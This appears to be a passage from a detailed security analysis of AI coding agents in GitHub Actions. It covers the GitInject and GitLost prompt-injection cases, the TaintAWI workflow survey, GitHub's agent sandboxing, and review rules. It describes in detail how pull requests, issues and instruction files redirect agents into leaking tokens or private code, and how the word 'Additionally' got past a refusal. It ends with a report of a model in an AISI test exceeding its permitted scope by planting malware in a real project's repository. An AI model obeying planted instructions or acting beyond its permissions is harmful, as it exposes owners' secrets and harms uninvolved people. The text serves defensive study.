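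Adding the author filter reduces successful attacks to 0/9 but loses one more task. That score was guaranteed, because all nine attacks come from outsiders and the filter refuses outsiders. The project also gives up automated review of outside contributions, the ones it knows least about. The filter does nothing about a hostile instruction file that has already been merged.

All nine attacks still succeed when the agent is forbidden to merge, because it can still publish a token or a misleading review. The restriction is still worth having because it prevents a manipulated review from automatically leading to a merge, a benefit the score doesn't reflect.

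The researchers didn't score human approval of each run because it changes the service they set out to test. A maintainer can block every attack by withholding approval, but an approved run leaves the agent as exposed as before, so approval helps only if the maintainer checks for instruction files first.

### Loading instructions from the owner's branch

Removing Markdown files is a crude defence because providers keep adding other kinds of configuration. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from non-Markdown files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these routes, but a Markdown filter wouldn't cover them.

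A more precise fix is to load instructions from the base branch, which the owner has already accepted, and treat the pull request's copies only as changes to review. Anthropic did this for some files after a related flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, a pull request could supply a configuration file for tool servers that made Claude Code Action run the attacker's code. Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action restores that file and the .claude settings folder from the base branch. If a harness treated every instruction file this way, instructions in a stranger's pull request would have no effect until someone merged them.

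GitHub moved in the other direction in July, when its *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer now takes instruction files and skills from the pull request's branch instead of the base branch. The reviewer also now reads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Using the pull request's branch lets a team try out new instructions before merging them, which is convenient when people trust each other. It also lets the author of a pull request influence how Copilot reviews it, which is the condition that GitInject's attacks rely on.

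GitInject didn't test Copilot, so its results don't show whether the same attacks work there. In the same update, GitHub put the reviewer behind a firewall by default, except on machines that customers run themselves. A firewall makes theft harder but doesn't stop an attacker from getting the reviewer to overlook a flaw. GitHub also notes that Copilot's reviews are comments by default and don't count towards required approvals, although a project can configure Copilot to approve pull requests. A team that does so should reconsider letting the pull request supply the reviewer's instructions. A setting that took instructions from the base branch for outsiders' pull requests and from the new branch for team members' would keep most of the convenience.

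Loading the file from the base branch doesn't prevent every attack on it. NVIDIA's AI red team showed that a malicious dependency could inject instructions into Codex through AGENTS.md. Such a dependency can already run code on the machine, so the attacker starts with much more access than a stranger who opens a pull request.

### Live runs compared with simulations

Researchers usually test agents against simulated tools, which is faster and cheaper than creating a repository for every attempt. To measure what simulations miss, Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results for 69 matched attacks with predictions from three simulation benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. In the live runs, 14 of these attacks had worked and 55 had failed.

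AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked, or 71.4%. It also predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. Misses usually happened because the simulated machine lacked something a real one has. When a model obeyed an instruction to read the token in the .git folder, the simulated command returned nothing, because no checkout step had put a token there. The simulation produced false alarms because it didn't enforce the sandbox and network limits that blocked those attacks on GitHub.

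InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 successful attacks and raised no false alarms. They still agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because they classed every attack as a failure and 55 of the 69 did fail. Overall agreement is therefore a poor way to judge a security test when most attacks fail.

The 71.4% figure shouldn't be read as a general failure rate for AgentDojo, which wasn't designed to imitate a build pipeline. Six of the ten tasks behind the comparison depend on things that exist only on a real GitHub machine, so the gap could be much smaller with a different mix of tasks.

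Live runs can also show that a workflow is not vulnerable to a suspected attack. The researchers used a model to generate attack ideas, one of which was to hide instructions in the output of a failing test. An agent that repairs failed builds would read the instructions and move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks first. The researchers dropped the attack, which would have appeared to be a serious vulnerability in a simulation.

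The platform can also change the outcome. The researchers repeated two of the attacks on Claude Code at GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. The attack through the instruction file worked in every run on both. The attempt to steal a token through the description failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face, perhaps because the agent there doesn't keep the description separate from the owner's instructions.

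### How much five runs can prove

An attack that fails five times in a row may still work on other runs. After zero successes in *n* runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample, has an upper limit of *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs, that limit is 43.4%. Likewise, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6%. Bringing the upper limit below 5% would take 73 runs without a success, and below 1% would take 381.

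The overall pattern is more reassuring than these limits suggest, because every attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. An attack with a true success rate of 20% would produce mixed results in five runs about two thirds of the time, so if such rates were common, some mixed results should have appeared. Most of the true rates are therefore probably close to zero or 100%.

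That doesn't rule out success rates of a few percent, which matter when an attacker can open many pull requests. The successful attacks are stronger evidence than the failed ones, because one stolen token proves that theft is possible. The clean results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 come from two instruction files and ten runs each.

### Tracing strangers' text through public workflows

GitInject shows what can happen in five workflows, but not how many real projects use similar ones. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) searched for unsafe designs in 13,392 public workflows that use AI components, from 10,792 repositories.

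Their tool, TaintAWI, reads workflow files without running them. It marks as tainted every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue title or pull request description. It then follows those values through variables, steps and jobs to see whether any reach an agent's prompt. If any do, TaintAWI treats the model's output as tainted too and follows it into later scripts. Finally, it discards any path that an outsider can't use, for example because only maintainers can start the job. TaintAWI doesn't count a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections as protection.

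TaintAWI reported 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable, 343 of them previously unknown. In 103 of the confirmed cases, the tainted text reached an agent that could act on it directly. In 419, a later script acted on the model's output, and 26 cases fell into both groups.

The second group shows another limit of taking tools away from a model. GitHub published a sample workflow in which a model with no tools summarised each new issue and a script posted the summary as a comment. The script inserted the summary straight into a shell command, so a summary with the right punctuation could end the comment early and make the machine run the rest as commands. GitHub corrected the sample in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported still used the old version.

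Checking the model's output helps only if the check covers every field. In one of Google's sample workflows, Gemini chose labels for a batch of issues and a script applied them. The workflow checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so an attacker could use one issue to change the labels on another. More than 100 projects had adopted this sample or something close to it before Google fixed it.

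The 496 confirmed cases are 3.7% of the workflows in the survey, but that isn't an estimate of how common the problem is among projects that use agents. The researchers found workflows by searching public repositories for particular components, which leaves out private projects and reviewers such as Copilot that run as a separate service. The cases also aren't independent, since GitHub's ai-inference component accounts for 393 of them and many are copies of the same sample. Some may belong to abandoned projects, since 156 of the 343 new cases were in repositories with no stars and no record of a successful run.

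Other errors make the count too low. The researchers examined 400 warnings from other scanners that TaintAWI had not reported and found that 13 were real. TaintAWI traces text from issues, descriptions, comments and commit details, but not from instruction files that arrive with the code, so the count also excludes GitInject's main attack. "Exploitable" here means that a stranger's text can reach a sensitive place, not that a particular model would obey it.

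The survey is more useful for seeing which designs go wrong. The ai-inference component has no built-in check on who starts it, and it accounts for 393 cases across 795 workflows. Claude Code Action, which by default requires whoever starts it to have write access, accounts for 13 cases and appears in 5,212 workflows. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the two components do different jobs, but so large a difference suggests that defaults matter a great deal. Of the 881 workflows where tainted text had a path to something sensitive, 335 were effectively protected by a check built into the component, while only 56 had a check that the project's own developers had added to the workflow.

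## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents in GitHub Actions to sort issues, investigate failed builds, update documentation and propose fixes. A maintainer describes the job in plain language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a pipeline job that restricts the agent by default. The product entered technical preview in February 2026 and left preview on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

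In July, between those dates, the firm Noma Security got an agent in one of these workflows to publish the contents of a private repository. The agent broke none of the limits placed on it.

### What GitHub assumes about the agent

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, sets out the product's threat model, or what its designers expect to go wrong. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse the channels it's allowed to use. The design is the same whether the cause is a stranger's injected text or the model's own mistake.

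GitHub also treats its own pipeline as part of the problem. Everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one zone of trust, so any program in the job can read the job's secrets, interfere with its tools and contact any address on the internet. This suits fixed scripts, which run faster and work together more easily without barriers between them. But when the job includes an agent, whoever controls the agent can reach everything else in the job. Cline's issue agent ran in this kind of job.

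Agentic Workflows therefore splits the work into parts with less trust between them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* states that the barriers should hold even if an attacker runs arbitrary code beside the agent, as long as the kernel, the container software and GitHub's own firewall and gateway have no exploitable flaws. This claim does not cover covert channels, which smuggle data out through mechanisms not designed to carry messages.

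### From a plain-language file to fixed permissions

The maintainer writes a text file that begins with settings for what starts the workflow, which tools the agent has, which domains it can contact and which changes it can request. Below the settings, the maintainer explains the task as they might to a colleague. A compiler then converts the file into a standard Actions workflow. The agent interprets the task, but its permissions are fixed before it starts.

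The compiler rejects unrecognised settings and expressions that aren't on an approved list. It pins each third-party component to a commit hash. In strict mode, the default, it also blocks write permissions for the agent's job and wildcards in the list of domains. Maintainers can add three outside scanners that look for common pipeline mistakes.

These checks confirm that the settings are valid but don't assess whether they make sense for the task, so an owner can still compile a workflow that reads public issues and holds a token for private repositories.

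When an event such as a new issue starts the workflow, a preliminary job checks the role of whoever triggered it. Another job cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags to plain text, removes links to domains that aren't on the allowlist and cuts off anything over half a megabyte. These changes prevent stray notifications and hidden markup, but they do little against a prompt injection written in ordinary English, because they leave ordinary sentences unchanged.

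### Credentials the agent can use but not read

The agent runs in a container on a private network, and its web traffic must pass through a firewall that allows only listed domains. As Anthropic learned with Cowork, allowing a domain lets the agent do anything that anyone can do there.

A coding agent needs the compilers, interpreters and scripts installed on the machine, so a completely sealed container would be of little use. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent access to the machine's own files, mostly read-only, and hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones.

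Two proxies keep credentials out of the agent's container. One holds the language model's key and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The other, called the gateway, manages the agent's tools, which run as separate programs called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server has its own container, and the gateway supplies any credentials it needs. GitInject stole the key for Google's model by recovering it from a process on the same machine. In GitHub's design, an agent that followed the same instruction should find no key to steal.

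A credential proxy prevents credentials from being stolen but not from being misused. GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't authenticate the programs that call it from inside the agent's container, so hostile code there could presumably send requests at the owner's expense. GitHub's default spending limits reduce this risk by stopping a run at 1,000 credits, or $10, and a workflow at $50 a day. They also cap the cost of GitInject's denial-of-wallet attack.

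The GitHub token has the same weakness, with more at stake. The agent can't copy the token, but it can ask the GitHub tool server to read anything the token can access. The tool server is read-only by default and offers only listed operations, such as reading an issue or searching code, so the agent can't use it to delete a repository.

### Five pull requests from an agent allowed three

An agent without write access still has to deliver its work, and GitHub handles this with staged writes, which it calls safe outputs. Suppose the online shop runs an agent every night to add missing tests to the payment code, with a limit of three pull requests per run. One night the agent requests five and includes a token in the description of one of them.

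Each time the agent calls the tool for opening a pull request, the tool only records the request in a file and saves the code changes separately as a patch. At this point there are five requests on the pipeline's machine and none in the repository.

Before the job uploads these files, a redaction step searches them for the value of every secret that the workflow's definition mentions. It replaces exact matches with the first three characters and some asterisks. If the token is one of those secrets, the description is now safe to publish. But if the agent copied the token from an old configuration file that a developer committed by mistake, its value isn't among those the step collected, so the step leaves it in place. The step would also miss a collected secret that the agent had encoded. A token in the code itself might get through too, because GitHub says the search covers every file in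 the folder but doesn't include patches in its list of file types.

The agent's job then ends, and it can affect things only through the files it leaves behind. Fixed rules check its requests against the workflow's settings. The settings allow at most three pull requests, so only three of the five the agent wanted can go ahead, whatever reason it gave. Other rules remove unwanted patterns, including links to unlisted domains.

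A separate detection job looks for threats that such rules can't define. It gives a second model the staged requests, the patch and the original prompt, and tells it to look for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy violations. This model has no write permissions and can only label the output safe or unsafe. If it finds the old token, the workflow stops and the shop gets none of that night's pull requests, not even the harmless ones. GitHub now also mentions a review policy as an alternative to blocking.

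If the model finds nothing, another job opens the three pull requests. Unlike the agent, that job has permission to write code to the repository. Rojas notes that an owner can also require a person's approval before any write job runs.

The old token is the weak point in this example, because only the second model can keep it from becoming public. GitHub suggests adding a dedicated scanner such as TruffleHog, which recognises credentials without a list of the project's own. This seems well worth doing for a repository with a long history.

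### Fixed rules and a second model

Most of GitHub's checks are deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same decision.

| Check | How it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Fixed rules about settings | Valid settings that grant too much access |
| Firewall | List of allowed domains | Misuse of an allowed domain |
| Integrity filter | The author's role and whether the project merged the content | Hostile text from a trusted account |
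| Secret redaction | Exact match with the workflow's secrets | Other secrets and encoded copies |
| Limits on staged writes | Type and number of changes | Harmful content in a permitted change |
| Clean-up of outgoing text | Fixed patterns | Harmful content in ordinary words |
| Threat detection | A second model's judgement | Whatever the second model misjudges |

Threat detection uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads text that the attacker may have shaped, so an argument that deceived the agent could also deceive the detector. The consequences are limited because a deceived detector can only let through a change that the fixed rules already permit.

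According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the deterministic checks don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. An owner might, for example, write a job that passes the agent's output to a script. That was the flaw in most of the vulnerable workflows in TaintAWI's survey.

The build cache needs similar care. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's job saves its cache before threat detection begins. GitHub's June restriction on caches doesn't cover scheduled runs like the shop's nightly agent. Cline's new rule of keeping caches out of release jobs makes sense here too.

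### Logging at each boundary

Each kind of traffic passes through a particular component, so GitHub can record it there. The firewall logs the destinations the agent contacts, the model proxy logs details of each request and response, and the gateway logs every tool call. Inside the container, GitHub also records access to environment variables, where programs often keep secrets. The workflow saves the prompt, the staged requests and the patch.

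Investigators of the Cline compromise could show that someone had filed a hostile issue, but not that the agent had followed the instructions in it. With a log of the agent's tool calls, they could probably have found out in minutes.

The same logs don't prevent anything on their own, but GitHub says it can also block traffic wherever it can watch it. In March it promised controls that would account for whether a repository was public or private, a difference that Noma's attack exploited four months later.

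### A public issue and a private README

Levi's *GitLost*, published by Noma on 6 July 2026, describes a test on repositories that Noma had set up. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

In a public repository, the researchers filed an issue that looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. The issue included a question about the contents of a README file among the ordinary business. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README from the public repository and another from a private one, then posted both in a public comment.

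Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the planted instruction at first but followed it when it began with the word "Additionally". Noma's explanation, which is plausible, is that the word made the instruction look like part of a task already under way. One successful run proves that the refusal was unreliable, but it doesn't prove that this word made the difference, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

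The stolen text was trivial, but a token that can read a private repository's README can normally read its source code too, and a single comment can hold a whole file.

### A leak through permitted channels

Most of GitHub's layers worked as intended. The agent didn't have to escape from its container. It didn't have to contact a forbidden domain either, because both the private file and the public comment were on GitHub. The design keeps the token away from the agent, but the agent didn't need to see it, since a tool would use it on request. The agent changed nothing in the private repository and wrote only a comment, a kind of change the workflow's owner had allowed.

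A search for secrets would have found little, because the leaked text was a README, not a credential. If threat detection was running, the second model must also have judged the comment safe. The only layer that clearly failed was the first model, which didn't refuse.

Each rule checked only one step at a time. The agent was allowed to read a private file and to post a public comment, and because no rule covered the two steps together, nothing stopped it from copying the file's contents into the comment. GitHub's threat model had included the misuse of permitted channels, but its fixed rules limited how many comments the agent could post and removed certain patterns from them, without checking where the text had come from.

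The test also shows the limits of checking who starts a run. An assigned issue looks as though a colleague has read and accepted it. Here an automation assigned the issue, so the stranger's text reached the agent without anyone reading it first. A team that uses assignment as a safety check should let only people assign issues.

The GitHub tool server was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had access to a private repository that the author of the issue might not have been able to open. The workflow also had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as did the GitHub connector that Willison used to illustrate the trifecta.

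### Product flaw or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reported it that way. There is a good argument for this view. GitHub knows which repositories are private, so it can recognise that private text is about to become public without relying on a model's judgement. It also promoted the kind of access that Noma exploited. Its announcement of the public preview in June (GitHub, 2026) quoted a customer at the car retailer Carvana who praised the product for making changes across multiple repositories.

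The argument that GitLost was a misconfiguration is that, by default, an agent can't read other private repositories. GitHub explains that the owner has to create a personal access token and add it to the workflow to allow this. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* likewise requires explicit authentication for any repository other than the workflow's own. Noma's test workflow had such a token, a public input channel and a public output channel. Expert Insights attributes GitLost less to missing defences than to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording.

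Most of the danger came from the extra token. If an organisation's agents can read only the public repository they work in, an attacker cannot get private code by opening an issue. Levi's claim that an attacker needed only to open an issue in an organisation that uses Agentic Workflows is therefore too broad.

Some developers blamed neither party. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argued that a private repository had only ever been an organisational boundary, and that it held while every reader was an employee. This overstates the case, because GitHub's access controls did keep outsiders from opening the private repository. The leak happened because someone gave an agent access to the repository and let outsiders send it input. Malhotra's practical advice is still sound.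 Organisations should assume that a single well-written issue could make such an agent publish anything it can read.

Noma disclosed its findings to GitHub before publishing them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it when the article was published.

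The Next Web also reports that GitLost has no code fix. No patch can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted request, but ordinary software can block private content from being posted publicly even if the model follows the request. The owner's settings were the immediate cause in Noma's test, so "misconfiguration" is a fair description. But GitHub's software accepted the dangerous combination of private access and public replies without a warning. The compiler already reads the workflow's trigger, tools and permitted outputs, so it could at least warn owners about that combination.

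### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

GitHub's most direct defence against hostile issues is integrity filtering, which hides content from authors whom the project doesn't trust enough. When the agent asks a tool for a list of issues, the gateway checks each issue's author and removes issues from authors below a minimum trust level before the list reaches the model. The gateway logs what it removed.

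*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes filters that look for malicious wording as a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers can always rephrase. Integrity filtering ignores the wording, so a more persuasive issue is no more likely to get through.

| Minimum level | What the agent can see |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
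| Approved | The above, plus content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | The above, plus content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything except content from blocked users |

According to its current documentation, GitHub automatically applies the "approved" level to public repositories whose owners haven't chosen one. Private repositories get no filter by default. That is reasonable if only employees write there, but less so if the company's software copies customers' emails or error reports into private issues.

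At the "approved" level, the filter would have hidden a stranger's issue from an agent that tried to fetch it, stopping the attack without relying on the model to refuse. Whether it would have stopped Noma's test depends on which account filed the issue, because the filter treats members of the organisation as trusted.

How the text reaches the agent may also matter. The gateway filters the results of tool calls, but GitHub describes another step that cleans the text of the triggering issue and passes it to the agent. An owner whose workflow uses that step should test whether a stranger's text still reaches the model.

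The filter wouldn't have prevented the agent from reading the private README. It checks whether content is trustworthy, not whether it is secret, and it treats everything in a private repository as approved. A separate setting limits which repositories the agent can access, and by default it includes every repository that the token can open. If the owner had restricted it to public repositories, the agent would have had nothing private to post, even if it had trusted everything in the issue. A workflow that only answers public questions would work just as well with this restriction.

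### What the filter costs an open project

At the default level, the shop's agent would not see the stranger's report about the refund test until a maintainer had read it and marked it as approved, either with a label or, if the project has turned on the feature, with a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down hides an item again. Approving a report is easy, but it brings back the human step that Cline wanted its agent to replace. In a project that gets hundreds of reports a week, the default may protect the triage agent by keeping most of those reports from it.

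GitHub recommends the "unapproved" level for community triage. This lets the agent read reports from people who have contributed before, while reports from newcomers have to wait for a human. An attacker can easily qualify, because anyone who gets a spelling correction merged becomes a contributor. GitHub suggests the "none" level for spam detection, which has to cover everyone, and advises owners to review the output before applying it.

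Approval by label also has a gap, because a person who files an issue on GitHub can edit it later and the label stays. Under GitHub's published rules, an item with an approval label counts as approved, so an attacker could submit a harmless report, wait for the label and then add the injection. It is therefore safest to run an agent on a stranger's issue immediately after someone has read it. Mindgard found a similar problem with trusted folders.

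A project can reduce this drawback by dividing the work. GitHub's example of a busy public repository uses the "approved" level for its downstream agents, which also saves money because the models have less to read. A project could put a triage agent in front of them that reads everything but has no access to private data and can only add labels. This comes close to the rule on dropping privileges that David C quoted. The owner has to make sure that the triage agent can't add the approval label itself. Otherwise a stranger could file an issue that manipulates the triage agent into approving it, and the downstream agents would then read it.

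Integrity filtering also depends on trusted accounts staying secure. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat the attacker's comments as approved.

### Secrecy labels without enforcement

Even with a perfect integrity filter, an agent could still leak private information by mistake. Suppose a maintainer at the shop asks in a public issue why refunds are failing, and the agent answers with a paragraph from a private incident report. Every author involved is trustworthy, but private information still becomes public, as it did in GitLost.

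To prevent such a leak, the system must keep a record of what the agent has read. GitHub Next says its software already labels data from private repositories and tracks where it goes. If GitHub also enforced those labels, an agent that had read the private README could no longer comment on a public issue. But GitHub Next acknowledges that the labels don't yet block anything, so integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

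GitHub makes a stronger claim on the product's home page, that its six layers "prevent agents from leaking private data". That is too strong for a workflow like Noma's, where the data could get out even if every layer worked as documented. Rojas reports that the October release added the option to run agents in small virtual machines, as well as enclaves to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. The virtual machines wouldn't have prevented GitLost, because the agent never left its container. The enclaves address the right problem, but an owner should try to reproduce the leak with a harmless file before relying on them.

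Owners who don't want to depend on a new feature can give the agent a token that covers only the public repository. If answering a question requires private code, the agent can post its answer in a private issue, and a maintainer can decide what to tell the public. The stranger then waits longer for a reply, which the maintainers have to write.

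## Pull requests written by agents: GitHub Copilot's coding agent

GitHub also runs Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), a hosted coding agent that can propose changes but can't merge them. A developer gives it a task, often by assigning it an issue, and it writes the code on a separate branch. A person then reviews the pull request as the final check, whereas GitHub Agentic Workflows can apply staged writes without that review.

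### From an assigned issue to a branch

Copilot works inside GitHub Actions, in a temporary environment behind a firewall. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, it can access only the repository it is working in. GitHub also lets it push to only one branch. If someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch whose name starts with "copilot/".

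Suppose a developer at the online shop assigns Copilot the stranger's issue about the refund test. Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else, but it does read the issue, which the stranger wrote. GitHub says in an account of its design principles that the agent acts for the person who started it, rather than the person who filed the issue. The person who started it must therefore be able to see everything the agent will read, so GitHub tries to remove invisible characters and hidden comments before the agent reads the text.

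This protects the shop only if the developer reads the issue before assigning it. In GitLost, an automation assigned the issue without anyone reading it. GitHub now offers automations that start Copilot on a schedule or when something happens in the repository, so a team that uses them should check who reads the text before Copilot does.

Copilot delivers its finished work as a draft pull request, or as a branch from which the developer can open one. Copilot can't mark a pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

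By default, the project's pipeline doesn't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access has looked at them and clicked a button. An owner can turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository. With the requirement on, a reviewer may have to start without results from the project's own tests. Developers who click the button many times a day may also stop looking at the changes first, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

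Copilot scans the code it writes for vulnerabilities, leaked secrets and dangerous dependencies, and requests a review from GitHub's AI reviewer. Owners can turn these checks off.

The last restriction is that whoever asked Copilot to create a pull request can't approve it, so the shop's developer needs a colleague to approve it.

### What the second person is for

SLSA's *Source* requires two-party review at Level 4, the highest level of its Source Track, which means two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. This is meant to stop anyone from changing the software alone, so an attacker has to deceive or corrupt two people, or take over both their accounts.

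SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent therefore can't be one of the two trusted persons required for two-party review, however good its code is.

With GitHub's restriction and one required approval, a second person has to take part. Whether this satisfies SLSA depends on whether the first person agreed to the code or only asked for a fix. A developer who reads Copilot's changes and then submits them can reasonably count as the uploader. If the developer assigns the issue without reviewing the resulting code, only the colleague has agreed to it, and the team should require two approvals.

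| Who wrote and checked the change | Trusted people who agreed to the code | SLSA's two-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer wrote it and a colleague approved it | 2 | Met |
| Copilot wrote it, the requester read and submitted it, and a colleague approved it | 2 | Met if the requester counts as the uploader |
| Copilot wrote it and a colleague approved it, but the requester never read it | 1 | Not met |
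| Copilot wrote it and only the requester reviewed it | 1 | Not met |
| Copilot wrote it and another model approved it | 0 | Not met |
| A trusted robot made it under a standing exception | 0 | Exempt |

GitHub's restriction only supports a project's existing rule on required approvals. If the project has no such rule, the developer can merge Copilot's work without a colleague's approval.

The restriction may also leave a gap when someone asks Copilot to revise an existing pull request. GitHub's wording covers the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but doesn't mention a colleague who later asks Copilot to revise it. If that colleague could also approve the revision, one person would have directed and approved the last change. SLSA requires reviewers to approve the final version, including anything added during the review, so a team should treat each new push from Copilot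 as unreviewed and have someone other than the person who requested it approve it.

The easiest part of SLSA to misuse is its exception for trusted robots. An organisation may let a robot merge changes that two people haven't reviewed, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. SLSA gives the example of Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. A coding agent such as Copilot might technically meet this condition, because a stranger who files an issue can't alter its software, but the stranger can still influence the code it writes. The exception suits robots whose code determines their behaviour, so a team shouldn't extend it to an agent that takes its task from text.

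### A model as the second reviewer

A team short of reviewers can't get the independence that two-party review depends on by having a second model approve the first one's work. As with GitHub's threat detection, text that manipulates the first model may also work on the second, and GitInject showed that an author can manipulate an AI reviewer. Two models from the same company may also miss the same problems. An AI reviewer can still find bugs that a tired colleague would miss, and it reads every line.

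The developer who requested the work usually also controls both models. That developer can start the authoring model, configure the reviewing model and rerun either one until the two agree. A dishonest employee could therefore get a change through two-model review without involving anyone else, which is what SLSA wrote its rule to prevent.

Having two people review each pull request takes time, because an agent speeds up writing code much more than reading it. Suppose a developer starts ten Copilot tasks a day and each result takes 20 minutes to review properly. Two reviewers would spend nearly seven hours a day between them. The team would have to start fewer tasks, ask for smaller changes or review less carefully. If nobody limits the number of open pull requests, reviews will probably become less careful, because that can happen without anyone deciding on it. OWASP warns that reviewers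 check the change they asked for and miss edits elsewhere, so they would probably skip those edits first.

A sensible compromise is to require two reviewers for changes that affect payments, permissions, the pipeline or the agent's own instructions, and one for other changes. The team then gives up the SLSA guarantee for code that only one person reviews. It also has to work out which files affect permissions, which is harder than it sounds.

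### An approved file that gets its power elsewhere

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) argues that approvals often cover too little. For example, a deployment workflow may contain only a command to run Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in other files. The approver sees the workflow, but those other files determine what it creates and what permissions it grants.

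Suppose the shop approves its deployment workflow on Monday. The system records the file's digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. On Tuesday, someone edits a separate Terraform file so that the deployed service can write to a storage bucket. On Wednesday, the system checks the workflow, finds the same digest and deploys the service with a permission that the approver never saw.

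The attacker needs only write access to the second file and doesn't have to forge anything or inject a command. Another team may own that file and review it less strictly. A coding agent could also make the edit by accident in a pull request that doesn't change the workflow. If the shop requires its security team's approval only for workflow changes, the edit wouldn't need it.

Hossen uses the term "authority set" for the files a run is configured to read. An approval has authority-set integrity if it covers all of these files and ends when any of them changes. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories to find out how often the narrower check fails. The table compares three kinds of approval on those commits.

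| What the approval covers | Commits that end the approval | Commits that change a file the run reads but leave the approval in force |
|---|---|---|
| The approved file only | 246 | 296 |
| The full authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The exact commit | 5,251 | 0 |

An approval that covered only one file would therefore have missed 54.6% of the relevant changes, all of which were made during ordinary development. That percentage doesn't apply to repositories in general, because Hossen searched for workflows that depend on other files. The rate ranged from 1 in 24 for program-generated workflows to 145 in 184 for files that set what a release deploys. The case for the wider check doesn't depend on the exact figure, since one unnoticed change to permissions can be enough.

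The simplest fix, which Hossen recommends where possible, is to approve one commit and deploy exactly that commit. This doesn't suit standing approvals, such as a rule that lets an agent run the deployment command all month, because any new commit would end them. An approval of the authority set would need renewing after about one commit in ten, which seems reasonable for a deployment.

The difficulty is listing the right files. Hossen audited 30 candidate lists by hand, changed 12 and discarded 10, seven of those because the list couldn't be completed. Codex and Claude Code did fairly well at the same task, covering every file in the audited list in 59 of 62 runs. But in two of the other three runs, the agent approved a Terraform deployment without listing any Terraform file, and nothing in the records of those two runs distinguished them from the successful ones. The agents also produced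 up to five different lists for the same task.

Hossen concludes that the agent may suggest the list but shouldn't decide it. The checker should calculate the digest itself and take the list from something it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs. This is right, because an agent that chose which files its approval covered could leave out the one it meant to change. The method covers only files in the repository. Packages, outside pipeline components and the state of the cloud account can also change what a deployment does, and each needs its own check.

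### A malicious pull request from outside

Copilot's limits protect a project from an agent its own developers started. A project also receives pull requests from strangers, whose agents don't have these limits and who may not disclose that they used an agent.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated company network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

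Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run, in which the instructions mistakenly told the model that the intended route into the network was off limits. After its permitted attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub. It decided to put malware in a GitHub repository, expecting the machine to download it, but the repository belonged to a real open-source project whose developers had no connection to the test.

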